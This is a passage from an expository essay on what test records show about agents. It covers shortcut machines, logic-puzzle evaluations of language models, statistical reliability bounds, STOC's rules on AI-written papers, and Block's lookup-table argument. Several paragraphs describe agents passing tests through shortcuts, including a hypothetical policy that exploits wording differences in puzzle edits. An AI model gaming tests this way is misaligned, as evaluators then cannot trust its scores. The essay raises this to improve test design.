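A better argument comes from E. Mark Gold's 1967 work on learning languages. Suppose a tester always names the smallest machine that fits the record so far, and the tests eventually include every possible input string. Finitely many machines are smaller than the true one (counting machines that always behave alike as one), and each that behaves differently from it will eventually fail a test. The tester therefore settles on a machine that behaves exactly like the true one, though the tester never learns that the answer has stopped changing. This argument doesn't assume that the world is simple. It also works for any fixed list of all the machines, including a perverse one that puts T first, so it supports choosing an order of preference and sticking to it, but doesn't show that the order should be by simplicity.

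The remaining justification is knowledge about where agents come from. If a machine's maker had few parts to spare, the maker probably didn't use eight states for a job that needs two. This seems to be the strongest justification, but the tester has to learn about the maker from somewhere other than the record. A shortage of parts can also be a reason to doubt the agent, because a maker who has to pass a test will look for the simplest machine that passes, which sometimes relies on a shortcut.

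If the tester of the even-or-odd machine uses only strings of 0s, a one-state machine that always answers "even" gets them all right, and it is simpler than the correct machine. If every test string contains at most one 1, a machine that answers "odd" forever after reading a 1 is also right every time. It has two states, like the correct machine, so simplicity gives no reason to prefer either. The stuck thermometer is simpler than a working one and just as accurate in the 20-degree room. An adder that keeps only eight binary digits has fewer parts than one that keeps sixteen, and it is correct for every sum up to 255, but it gives 200 + 100 as 44. In each case the shortcut is no more complicated than the real rule because it leaves out something that never varied, or never mattered, under normal conditions. Simplicity is therefore least reliable when the record comes from a narrow range.

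Which rule is simpler also depends on what we count. A version of T built for a thousand-step experiment has 2,002 states, against two for S, so it looks far more complicated. Written as a computer program, though, T is just S with a counter and one extra line that reverses the answer after step 1,000. Adding a yes-or-no variable likewise takes one line but may double the number of states. The language matters too. For Goodman's speakers of "grue", "all emeralds are green" takes longer to say than "all emeralds are grue". Switching between general-purpose programming languages provably changes the length of the shortest program for any task by at most a fixed amount. But that amount can easily be larger than the difference in length between two particular rules, so the choice of language may decide which of them is simpler.

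### Seven rival policies for logic puzzles

A tester who distrusts bounds and simplicity can list the rivals that seem worth worrying about. Grunsky notes that a finite class of machines can always be checked with a finite set of tests. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Accuracy*, apply this idea to tests of reasoning in language models and can work out whether a test design is good enough before running any model.

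The tests are small logic puzzles. Each has a set of facts and rules and a statement that is true, false or undetermined, and a separate program computes the right answer. Every puzzle comes in three versions: the original, an edit that changes the right answer, and an edit that does not. The answers are labeled A, B and C, and the labels can be assigned in six ways. The tester can either let the model write its choice or compare the probabilities it gives the three labels. That makes 3 × 6 × 2 = 36 combinations for each puzzle.

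Luo and colleagues then define seven policies, or fixed ways of responding. The ideal policy changes its answer when it should and keeps it when it should, under every labelling and both ways of answering. Another never changes its original answer, and another changes it after any edit. The rest include one that always picks the same label and some that succeed only under certain labellings or with one way of answering. All seven answer the original puzzle correctly in the form a tester would normally use, so a test with only unaltered questions cannot distinguish them, however many questions it contains.

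| What the test includes | Combinations | Classes it separates | Policies it confuses with the ideal one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original puzzles only | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| + edits that change the answer | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| + edits that don't | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| + both ways of answering | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| + all six labellings | 36 | 7 | 0 |

The full design separates all seven policies. If the tester leaves out the edits that change the answer, three policies again look ideal. If the tester leaves out any one of the other three additions, one does. A tester who only wants to distinguish the ideal policy from the other six needs just two well-chosen combinations. One has to use an edit that changes the answer and the other an edit that doesn't, and they have to use different ways of answering. There are 26 such pairs.

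Luo and colleagues also found this difference in practice when they ran the puzzles on two small language models from 2024. In the first set of trials, the models answered 232 of the 576 original questions correctly, but they also responded correctly to both edits in only 32 of those cases. Usually they kept their old answer when it should have changed. In a later set, balanced across all six possible changes of answer, they scored 62 percent on the original questions and 32 percent on the stricter standard.

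Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee covers only the seven policies on the list. They also report that the two kinds of edit differ in length and wording. An agent with an eighth policy could use these differences to guess whether the answer should change, and might then match the ideal policy in all 36 combinations without following the logic. A tester who thought of this policy could rewrite the edits to remove the differences. By Moore's argument, there would then be a ninth policy to consider, and the tester would have to decide on grounds other than the record whether it was worth worrying about.

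## How much a clean record does support

A clean record can make most candidate agents very unlikely, even if it can't narrow them down to one. A pupil who gets twenty multiplication problems right might be following a strange rule that fails on the twenty-first, but almost certainly isn't picking numbers at random. We can calculate how unlikely each candidate is with Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence.

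### Odds and likelihood ratios

To compare two accounts of an agent, we take the probability of the observed answers if one account is true and divide it by their probability if the other is true. The result is the likelihood ratio, and the theorem tells us how to use it:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose an agent answers ten yes-or-no questions correctly. A competent agent that never misses such questions was certain to do this. An agent that guesses by tossing a coin had a probability of (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1,024 to 1 in favour of competence. If we initially thought the agent was equally likely to be competent or a coin-tosser, we should now be almost sure that it is competent. But suppose that only one of 1,024 candidates is competent and the rest toss coins. On average, about one of the coin-tossers will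 also get a perfect score, so a candidate with a perfect score has only about an even chance of being the competent one.

The figure of 1,024 also depends on how the incompetent agent answers. If the right answer to all ten questions was "yes", an agent that says "yes" to everything is certain to pass, so the ratio for that agent is 1.

Thermometers A and B are both certain to read 20 in the 20-degree room, so even 10,000 correct readings leave the odds between them unchanged. The readings can still raise our confidence in both. Suppose we start by giving an agent a 98 percent probability of being a coin-tosser, 1 percent of being competent everywhere, and 1 percent of being competent only under normal conditions. After ten correct answers under normal conditions, these become about 5, 48 and 48 percent. Another 10,000 correct answers would bring the last two figures to 50 percent each, which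 is the highest they can both go.

### A thousand tests without a failure

Most agents that people test do better than guessing but still fail in some share p of cases. If a tester draws n cases at random from normal conditions, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. A fault that shows up in 1 case in 1,000 therefore has a 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, chance of not appearing in 1,000 random tests. It takes about 3,000 tests to bring that chance below 5 percent.

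A failure rate of about 3/n would give a clean record on n tests only 5 percent of the time, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this rate the 95 percent upper bound. For 1,000 clean tests it is 0.3 percent. For the pupil's twenty problems, if the teacher chose them at random, the exact bound is about 14 percent, so the pupil could get more than a thousand of the 8,100 two-digit problems wrong and still have a 5 percent chance of a perfect test.

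The probability that the failure rate is below 3/n depends on what we believed before the tests, so the bound alone doesn't establish that this probability is 95 percent. Suppose a program is equally likely to have no faults or to have one that shows up in 1 case in 1,000. The probability that it has no faults rises from 50 to 73 percent after 1,000 clean tests, and to about 95 percent after 3,000.

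None of this helps with a fault that appears only in conditions the tester never samples. Such a fault causes no failures in the sampled cases, so adding more tests of the same kind won't reveal it. The 3/n bound applies only to the conditions from which the tester drew the cases. Trained models that are more accurate under normal conditions are often more accurate under changed ones too, which may give the tester some reason for optimism, but that evidence comes from the records of other models.

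### One failure in a billion hours

Even when the tests cover the right conditions, some users need failure rates too low for testing to establish. A target often quoted for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, defend this target as reasonable. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that flies for 30 years would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems. But by the 3/n rule, a tester would need three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years, to support that rate.

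Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, did a similar calculation at NASA for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. On average, it would run for ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Testing ten copies at once would reduce the expected wait to about 114,000 years, and testing 10,000 would reduce it to 114 years, but these systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies. After either wait, the tester would have seen only one failure, which is too few for a good estimate.

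Fixing faults as they appear doesn't shorten the wait enough, because testing tends to find the frequent faults first. Butler and Finelli used data on a program whose failure probability per input was 0.98 after one bug fix and 0.0008 after six. They extended the trend and found that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required rate, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of running.

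Littlewood and Strigini also give a Bayesian version of the argument. If an observer starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and then sees it run for t hours without failing, the probability for that observer that it will run for another s hours without failing is t/(t + s). This is one half when s equals t, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. Its chance of lasting another billion hours is about one in a million.

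An observer who starts with a more favourable opinion can end up more confident, but most of that confidence then comes from the opinion. In one example, an observer who wants to claim an even chance of a million failure-free hours after testing for only a thousand essentially has to believe the claim before testing begins.

Littlewood and Strigini consider several other kinds of evidence that could justify such a belief. One is the past success of the method used to build the program. If a method has worked n times out of n and we knew nothing about it beforehand, the probability that it works next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, there is still an 8 percent chance that the next program falls short. Another approach is to have separate teams write versions of a program and let the versions vote. This would work very well if the versions failed independently, but an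 input that is hard for one team tends to be hard for the others. Combining all this evidence helps, but Littlewood and Strigini don't think it comes close to making up a gap of several factors of ten.

Some systems are exceptions because they can be tested much faster than they are used. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system which receives one input a day would need only about 1.3 years of testing if testers can run ten inputs per second. A flight-control system already receives ten or more inputs every second, so testers have no idle time to skip. Computers have also become much faster, and in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier article, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that testers can now simulate far more hours of operation. The doubt is then whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks the answers is correct. Littlewood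 and Strigini also reject the fixed limits that some readers attributed to them, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding class of software, while recognising that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. British nuclear guidelines of the early 1990s barred designers from assuming that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed a lower risk also had to have separate safety mechanisms. A tester could support a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands with about 30,000 random tests that produced no failures.

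### Would the agent have failed?

The philosopher Deborah Mayo approaches the matter without prior probabilities. On Mayo's severity requirement, passing a test supports a claim only if the claim would probably have failed the test had it been false. The same clean record can therefore support one claim well and another hardly at all. Here is what 1,000 random tests without a failure would do for five claims:

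| Claim | Chance of at least one failure if the rate were at the stated limit |
|---|---|
| Fails in fewer than 1 in 100 normal cases | Over 99.9% |
| Fails in fewer than 3 in 1,000 normal cases | 95% |
| Fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 normal cases | 63% |
| Fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 normal cases | 10% |
| Also works in conditions never sampled | 0% for a fault found only there |

A broad claim such as "this agent is competent" is hard to test because it can be false in many ways. Someone can always describe an agent, like the machine in Moore's proof, that would have passed every test and then failed. If such an agent counts as a way the claim could be false, no finite test of the claim is severe. Mayo advises breaking such claims up and testing for particular errors one at a time. This is good advice for a tester who knows which errors to look for, but it doesn't establish how many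 there are.

A claim can also pass a severe test without being probable. In the earlier example, only one of the 1,024 candidates was competent. Any given coin-tosser had a 99.9 percent chance of missing at least one question, so the claim that a perfect scorer wasn't guessing has passed a severe test, but it has only about an even chance of being true. Mayo holds that the mix of candidates in the pool doesn't tell us how well a particular claim has stood up to testing. That may be so, but an employer who has to pick someone from the pool needs to know how likely a perfect scorer is to be competent.

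### When imitation becomes cheap

On either approach, the weight of a correct answer depends on how often incompetent agents would also produce it. Suppose competent agents produce a certain answer 90 percent of the time and incompetent ones 1 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio is 90, so a prior probability of 50 percent that the agent is competent rises to 99 percent. Now suppose the answer and the competent agents stay the same, but incompetent agents learn to produce the answer 30 percent of the time. The probability then rises only to 75 percent. If they learn to produce it 90 percent of the time, the probability stays at 50 percent.

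This problem now affects research papers in theoretical computer science. STOC, one of the field's leading conferences, changed its rules for 2027. The programme committee explains in *Explaining the New Policies* that it did so because AI tools make it much easier to write papers on important open problems without understanding the problem or the area. A proof can be correct even if its author doesn't understand it. But a paper used to be good evidence that its author could explain the result and answer questions about it, and the committee wants speakers who can do that. The committee was also worried about the number of submissions. STOC received about 800 in each of the two previous years, and its public list for 2027 has 1,665.

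The new rules limit each author to five submissions and require a video for every paper. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require an author to appear in the video and explain the main results and the ideas behind the proofs for 20 to 30 minutes. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides but not to give the talk. The committee describes the paper as the main thing under review, and reviewers don't have to watch the video. Yet the instructions allow reviewers to reject a paper because of a poor talk, without considering its technical merits.

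The video is useful as long as it is hard to make a good one without understanding the paper. In *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow judges that faking the whole video with AI is possible but too expensive for now. He also expects reviewers to notice when an author reads out an AI-written script. If faking the video becomes affordable, or reviewers can no longer spot such a script, the video will become weaker evidence of understanding, just as the paper did.

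Fortnow also worries about authors who aren't native speakers of English. A poor talk may be weaker evidence that they don't understand their paper. Suppose 90 percent of authors who don't understand their paper give a poor talk, compared with 10 percent of native speakers who do understand theirs. For a native speaker, a poor talk then has a likelihood ratio of 9 to 1 against understanding. If 40 percent of non-native speakers who understand their paper give a poor talk, the ratio for them is only a little over 2 to 1. A reviewer who uses the same standard for everyone will treat non-native speakers unfairly.

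Hiring committees have a harder job because they judge people as well as papers. In *How Will We Judge?*, Fortnow (2026) reviews the evidence they have relied on. AI makes it easier to prove theorems and write them up, so a long list of papers is less informative, yet many committees were counting papers even before this. Papers in the field list authors alphabetically, which hides who did what. Disclosures of AI use could help, but once committees judge people by them, people will write them with that in mind. Recommendation letters were already as positive as their writers could honestly make them, and AI now seems to write many of them.

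Fortnow recommends guidelines from a group of theory faculty, who propose that committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, chosen by the candidate, and any number of earlier ones. They also suggest testing how well candidates understand those works, for example by having them explain the mathematics at a blackboard. Treating older papers differently fits the arithmetic above, because imitation was harder when they were written and each is still better evidence that its author understands the work. If understanding makes an author no more likely to produce a new paper, even thirty new papers leave the odds that the author understands unchanged. A blackboard session is better evidence than a video because the committee can ask a question that the candidate hasn't rehearsed.

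### A rule against reading too much into behaviour

Some researchers would go further and discount the behaviour of AI systems almost entirely. People easily see minds in machines, as they did with ELIZA, an early chatbot that played a therapist. In *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, a manuscript on the PhilSci Archive, Rushing (2024) finds a common rule in the work of critics such as Emily Bender, Alexander Koller and Gary Marcus. Under this rule, passing a behavioural test is no evidence that an AI system has a general cognitive ability unless there is a theoretical reason to think so. One such reason might be that the system has a feature like symbol grounding, a connection between its words and the things they refer to.

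Rushing states the rule as four conditions on probabilities. First, passing the test does not by itself change the probability that a system has the ability. Second, passing raises that probability among systems with the feature. Third, failing lowers it among systems without the feature. Fourth, a system that has passed is more likely to have the ability if it is also known to have the feature. Rushing proves that anyone who accepts all four conditions must think the feature more probable after a failed test than after a passed one.

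Some made-up figures for the probability of the ability show why:

| | Passes the test | Fails the test |
|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | 90% | 70% |
| Lacks the feature | 30% | 10% |
| All systems | 50% | 50% |

The figures in the first two rows are higher for systems that pass, but the rule requires the figure in the bottom row to be the same whether a system passes or fails. That is possible only if a smaller share of the systems that pass have the feature. Here the shares must be one third of those that pass and two thirds of those that fail. On these figures, a trash can's failure to answer our questions should make us more inclined to think it has symbol grounding, which is absurd.

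The proof is sound and rules out the claim that behaviour alone is worth exactly nothing, but few people need a claim that strong. A cautious critic could say instead that behaviour alone is worth very little. Rushing argues that this weaker claim also fails, because either it leads to the same absurd result in most cases or we have to believe that nearly everything passes the test.

This part of the argument is weaker. Rushing's own theorem allows an exception, in which passing tells us very little about systems that lack the feature, and that seems to be just what the critics believe. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 AI systems have the feature:

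| | Pass | Of these, have the ability | Fail | Of these, have the ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 with the feature | 18 | 16 | 2 | 1 |
| 980 without it | 588 | 1 | 392 | 0 |

Passing the test raises the probability that a system has the ability from 1.8 to 2.8 percent. It also raises the probability that the system has the feature, from 2 to 3 percent, so the absurd result doesn't arise. About 61 percent of the systems pass, which is believable for systems trained to produce answers like these.

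Rushing measures evidence by how many percentage points it adds to a probability, which can mislead when an ability is rare. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 raises a probability of one in a million to about one in a thousand. This is strong evidence even though it adds only a tenth of a percentage point, and a few more results like it would make the ability very probable.

Rushing's alternative to the rule is to list the ways a system might have produced the behaviour, judge how likely each one is, and weigh the behaviour accordingly. We should also consider a theory of cognition less probable if a system does something the theory ruled out. Rushing's method is close to working out a likelihood ratio and needs the same information. In the example above, the test is weak because 60 percent of the systems without the feature pass it. To find out whether a real test is any better,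 a tester has to learn how often such systems pass it, and can start by giving it to some that are known to lack the feature.

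## When two agents agree on every input: does the process matter?

An agent that lacks an ability might still pass every possible test of it. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy described such an agent in 1956, in the preface to *Automata Studies*, which also contained Moore's theorem. Their machine looks up each response in a "dictionary" that covers every possible input and takes earlier inputs into account. With a suitable dictionary, it would pass the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. But it wouldn't be doing what people ordinarily call thinking. Shannon and McCarthy suggested that a better definition of thinking would have to consider how a machine arrives at its responses, just as we distinguish a person who works out an answer from one who has memorised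 it.

Ryle's schoolboy answers by rote, so a teacher can expose him by setting a problem he hasn't memorised. The same test doesn't work on the dictionary machine, because its dictionary contains the answer to every problem. Anyone who thinks the machine lacks an ability has to explain why, given that all its answers are right.

### A machine that looks up conversations

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block developed this idea into an argument about intelligence, by which he means the possession of thought or reason. He argues against the view that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. Defining intelligence as a capacity avoids some familiar objections, because a paralysed person, or a clever person pretending to be stupid, still has the capacity to respond sensibly even though they don't.

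There are only finitely many strings of sentences that a person can type in an hour. Block imagines a huge team of programmers who list all the strings that form a conversation in which one party replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might answer as Block's Aunt Bertha would. When the judge types a sentence A, the machine searches the list for conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. If the judge then types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It continues this way for the whole hour.

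The argument then has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A machine that only looks up stored conversations could have the capacity to reply sensibly to anything a judge types.
2. Such a machine would not be intelligent.
3. So the capacity to reply sensibly is not enough for intelligence, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

### The size of the table

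Block himself raises an obvious difficulty with the first premise. The psychologist George Miller estimated that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words. Suppose only 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible conversations.

A machine could use a smaller table by storing only one reply to each thing the judge might say at each point. The number of entries would then depend only on what the judge could say in 50 sentences, but it would still be about 10⁷⁵⁰, far too many to store. Even a conversation with six sentences from the judge, or 120 words, would need 10⁹⁰ entries, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ particles.

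The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, turns this difficulty into an argument for the test. He estimates how much information the universe could hold if every region of the smallest physically meaningful size stored one bit, and rounds the answer up to 10²⁰⁰ bits. Ordinary English carries about one bit per character, so each added character roughly doubles the number of likely conversations. After about 670 characters, which is about 140 words or less than a minute of speech, the likely conversations outnumber the bits the universe could hold. Even if the estimate were too low by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, about 800 words would be enough.

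In a later article, *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), Shieber also takes account of the time that signals need to cross such an enormous store. His calculations give the longest spoken test that a machine of this kind could pass:

| Store | Longest test |
|---|---|
| As large as the universe, ignoring signal time | 36.6 seconds |
| Ten times that radius, ignoring signal time | 37.2 seconds |
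| Any size, allowing for signal time | About 27 seconds |
| One mile in radius, with a trillion bits per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

A table that covers only a tiny share of possible conversations might still, by chance, include the one the judge chooses. Shieber therefore relies on repeated tests with questions drawn at random. Suppose an agent can handle no more than half of all possible conversations. Its chance of handling at least 75 out of 100 randomly chosen ones is less than 1 in 500, and its chance of handling at least 750 out of 1,000 is less than 1 in 10²⁶. An agent that does this well can almost certainly handle more than half of all possible conversations, which is far too many to store.

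A judge who works from a list of stock questions can't draw this conclusion, because a small table could cover the list. Someone who only reads the transcript afterwards can't draw it either, because they don't know how the judge chose the questions. Shieber compares this to a rigged demonstration of a program, which may convince an audience that doesn't know someone chose the questions to suit the program. A transcript that is strong evidence for a judge who chose the questions freely is therefore weak evidence for someone who only reads it.

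The argument also depends on the range of inputs. All 8,100 products of two-digit numbers would fit in a booklet, so a perfect score on all of them can't rule out memorisation. There are 8.1 × 10³⁹ ordered pairs of 20-digit numbers, and the one-mile store in the table above would hold only about 10²⁸ bits, so a pupil who correctly multiplies random pairs of that size can't be looking up complete answers.

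Ruling out a complete table doesn't rule out every simple trick. Block suggests a hybrid that combines a modest number of stored conversations with ELIZA-like tricks, and points out that it would only have to converse as well as an ordinary, easily bored person. Shieber accepts that another argument against Turing's test might succeed even though the one from memorisation fails.

Block's main reply is that the machine doesn't have to be physically possible. If intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly, anything with that capacity is intelligent, even something that could exist only in a universe with different physics. One conceivable exception is enough to refute a definition, just as we could refute a definition of life by showing that it implies paper clips are alive.

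Shieber grants that this is right in principle, and that passing the test doesn't logically guarantee intelligence. But someone talking to an actual machine doesn't need a logical guarantee, and can ignore a table too large to fit in the universe when judging what the machine is probably doing. In a later article, Shieber goes further and calls the objection from memorising machines invalid. That seems fair if the objection is about machines that someone might meet, but the physical limit doesn't answer the objection to the definition.

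### Does the lookup machine lack anything?

Block defends the second premise by arguing that the programmers deserve the credit for the machine's good replies. If the machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun for exactly that conversation. Block says that the machine has the intelligence of a toaster. This need not be true of every programmed machine. A machine with general ways to learn and solve problems could find answers that its programmers had never considered.

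He supports this with a story about chess. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, playing black against one and white against the other. He copies each grandmaster's moves against the other, so they are really playing each other. We can learn nothing about Jones's own chess ability from his brilliant moves. But Jones would have no moves to copy if one of the grandmasters left, much as Temp's thermometer would become unreliable without the hidden helper. The story therefore doesn't isolate the effect of process, since Jones and a real master would soon play differently on their own. The lookup machine, by contrast, needs no help once the programmers have finished.

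Block also says that the machine would be just as unintelligent if its table had arisen by cosmic accident, without any programmers. He thinks the machine lacks sufficiently rich processing. He admits that he can't say exactly what this richness consists of, though it may involve applying general principles to solve problems and learn.

The premise therefore depends largely on intuition. Most people would share the intuition, but they may have acquired it from experience with ordinary memorisers, who fail when the question changes. That experience is a poor guide to a machine that, by assumption, never fails during the hour. The intuition may still be right, but it is less certain than the toaster comparison suggests.

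The premise allows an intelligent agent to think differently from people. Block imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and enjoy our films. Psychologists then discover that their minds work very differently from ours. It would be prejudice to decide for that reason that the Martians had never been intelligent. Block claims only that at least one kind of process, looking up whole replies in a table, is not intelligent, however good the replies are.

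The machine is still fully competent at conversation if the stated range is typed conversations of up to an hour. That is enough for a user who needs only sensible replies within that time. The process matters to someone who wants to say that the machine thinks or understands, or who wants to know what it will do after the hour is up.

### Can a definition mention only behaviour?

A defender of the behavioural definition could point to that sixty-first minute and require an intelligent agent to be able to continue indefinitely. Block answers that people die, so they would fail this requirement too. The defender may reply that a person could continue if we ignored death, boredom and limits on memory. But that reply separates a person's ability to use language from their memory and motivation, so it relies on a description of how a person works inside, which the definition was supposed to avoid.

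The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a different repair, which counts sensible replies as intelligent only if the agent avoids an exponential explosion of search, meaning that the resources it needs must not multiply with every further step of the conversation. Block regards this as a concession, because it too places a condition on the process. He also thinks the condition is unclear. Some version of his machine may qualify if the agent only has to postpone the explosion until the conversation ends, but people may not qualify if the agent has to avoid it altogether.

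Shieber adopts a version of Dennett's condition that limits how much an agent can store. He accepts that this is a condition on the process, but argues that a judge can check it by talking to the agent, because a lookup table that could sustain a long enough conversation would be larger than the universe. His view is closer to Block's than it seems, since intelligence may depend on the process, as Block maintains, even if behaviour, together with the physical limits on storage, may be good evidence about that process.

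### Weak and strong equivalence

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn distinguished two kinds of equivalence between agents. Agents are weakly equivalent if they give the same output for every input, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same procedure to get from input to output. Suppose one clerk works out 23 × 14 by adding 23 fourteen times, a second uses long multiplication and a third looks it up. All three answer 322, and if they also agree on every other product, they are weakly equivalent. A computer that follows the second clerk's steps is strongly equivalent to that clerk, even though the two are made of different materials.

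Whether two agents use the same procedure depends on how closely we look. Two clerks who both use long multiplication may still recall 3 × 4 in different ways. We also choose, in part, what to count as output. If we include the time an answer takes, the clerk who adds will be much slower on 23 × 94 than on 23 × 14, and is no longer even weakly equivalent to the others. So a difference in process may go unnoticed simply because the tester recorded only the answers.

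### Two speakers of a tiny language

The philosopher Gareth Evans devised an example in 1981 that shows how procedures can differ. His language has ten names, *a* to *j*, and ten predicates, *F* to *O*. Each sentence combines one predicate with one name, so there are 100 sentences. The name *a* refers to John and *b* to Harry, while *F* means "is bald" and *G* means "is happy", so *Fa* means that John is bald and *Gb* means that Harry is happy.

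Suppose two speakers know a language of 100 sentences, each combining one of ten names with one of ten predicates. One speaker has 100 rules, one for each sentence. The other has 21 rules, with ten for the names, ten for the predicates and one for combining them. Both give the same meaning for every sentence, so they are weakly equivalent over the whole language, and no further question about what those sentences mean can distinguish them.

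Now teach both speakers a new name, *k*, by telling them that *Fk* means that Mary is bald. The first speaker gains a rule for that one sentence. The second can work out that *k* refers to Mary, and so also understands *Gk* and the other eight sentences that contain the new name. Damage separates the speakers too:

| Event | Speaker with 100 sentence rules | Speaker with rules for the parts |
|---|---|---|
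| Hears what *Fk* means | Understands 1 new sentence | Understands 10 new sentences |
| Loses one sentence rule, or the rule for *a* | Loses 1 sentence | Loses 10 sentences |
| Loses the rule for combining words | Has no such rule | Loses all 100 sentences |

The second speaker's procedure is better for learning, but the first speaker's is less fragile. Someone with a fixed set of 100 sentences and an unreliable memory might reasonably prefer the first speaker's list.

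The example also helps with an old problem in the philosophy of language. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language*, different sets of basic rules can yield the same meanings for all sentences, so philosophers have asked which set a speaker knows. A set of rules may fit everything a speaker says without being the set the speaker uses, just as a cyclist's movements fit equations of physics that the cyclist need not know. Wright (1986) explains that on Evans's view the rules describe a speaker's dispositions to form beliefs about what sentences mean, so the speaker need not be able to state them. If one rule for *a* actually underlies all ten sentences about John, a speaker who stops understanding one of those sentences should tend to stop understanding the other nine too.

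These differences are also differences in behaviour. The speakers agreed on every sentence but not in every condition, because the conditions an agent can meet include lessons and injuries. Since the first speaker would answer wrongly after the lesson, the two differ in competence over any range that includes learning new words. Block's machine is harder to separate from a person in this way, because the programmers have already listed conversations in which the judge teaches Aunt Bertha a new word in the tenth minute and she uses it properly in the twentieth. But they have not provided for damage. Erasing part of the tape would remove some conversations and leave others intact, even if both sets used all the same words.

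A third speaker might have two separate rules for *a*, one for use with the predicates *F* to *J* and the other for use with *K* to *O*. This speaker also gets all 100 sentences right, so their answers don't reveal that the rule is split. But a speaker who lost one of the two rules would lose only five sentences about John, and neither rule would cover a new, eleventh predicate.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

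*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares neural networks that differ in roughly this way. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another. Each network takes the position of one pixel and gives that pixel's colour, so running it on every pixel produces a picture that shows its answer to every input. We can therefore check whether two networks agree on every input by looking at their pictures, which is impossible for programs that converse.

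One network draws a skull and came from Picbreeder, an online experiment in which people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing ones they liked. Kumar and colleagues trained a second network to draw the same skull, using stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error. They also converted the Picbreeder network into the layered form of an ordinary network without changing what it computes. Each internal unit's responses also form a picture, so they could see how each network builds up the skull. They found that these internal pictures looked radically different in the two networks.

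They call the trained network's organisation a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because separate parts of the network handle what should be a single idea, like the third speaker's two rules for *a*. It is entangled because things that should be independent affect each other. In an image generator with this fault, changing someone's hair colour might also change the leaves in the background. The Picbreeder network came much closer to having one independent part for each idea.

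The difference shows when someone alters the weights. Kumar and colleagues varied them gradually and report that the better-organised networks were far better at varying a picture's underlying concepts while preserving its regularities. This matters for learning, which consists of changes to the weights. In their example, a network does arithmetic in one place for calculus and in another for physics. If it learns a better method for calculus, its physics doesn't improve.

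So networks can agree on every input and still differ in how they respond to being changed, as Evans's speakers do. There is little evidence for anything broader. Each network draws a single picture, and Kumar and colleagues call this a toy domain. They expect fracture to harm large models most where training examples are scarce, but the skull experiment can't test that, because the picture contains every input and both networks get all of them right. The comparison also doesn't identify the cause of fracture, because Picbreeder differs from standard training in several ways. It uses a different search method, has no fixed target and lets people choose what to keep. Kumar and colleagues don't claim that gradient descent always produces fracture, and they think other methods may also produce it when used to reach a single fixed goal.

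### Is behaviour enough evidence?

In *Beyond Behavior*, Konigsberg (2026) argues that AI research has followed Turing too closely. Developers treat a high score on a test of "reasoning" or "understanding" as evidence that the system reasons or understands. But a system that works out its answers and one that has memorised them can get the same score. Konigsberg considers behaviour indispensable evidence, but argues that it can't support such claims alone. When we judge that another person is in pain, we also know that the person has a nervous system like ours, grew up as we did and shares our evolutionary history. We have no such background knowledge about a machine.

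Konigsberg compares the situation to psychology before the late 1950s, when many psychologists refused to consider anything except observable behaviour. One of the best examples of what came afterwards is a 1971 experiment in which Shepard and Metzler showed people pairs of drawings of block structures and asked whether the two were the same object seen from different angles or mirror images. The time people took rose linearly with the angle between the drawings, by about one second for every 60 degrees. People seemed to be turning one object in their minds until it matched the other, which could not have been discovered from their right and wrong answers alone.

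But response times are behaviour too, as are patterns of error and the effects of a lesson, which separated Evans's speakers. The mental-rotation experiment is therefore a better argument against scoring only correct answers than against relying on behaviour. Konigsberg's stronger claim, that no behavioural test can tell a reasoner from a table, holds for an unlimited table whose timing also matches the reasoner's. For a table that someone could build, Shieber's calculation suggests that a fairly short conversation would be enough to tell the two apart.

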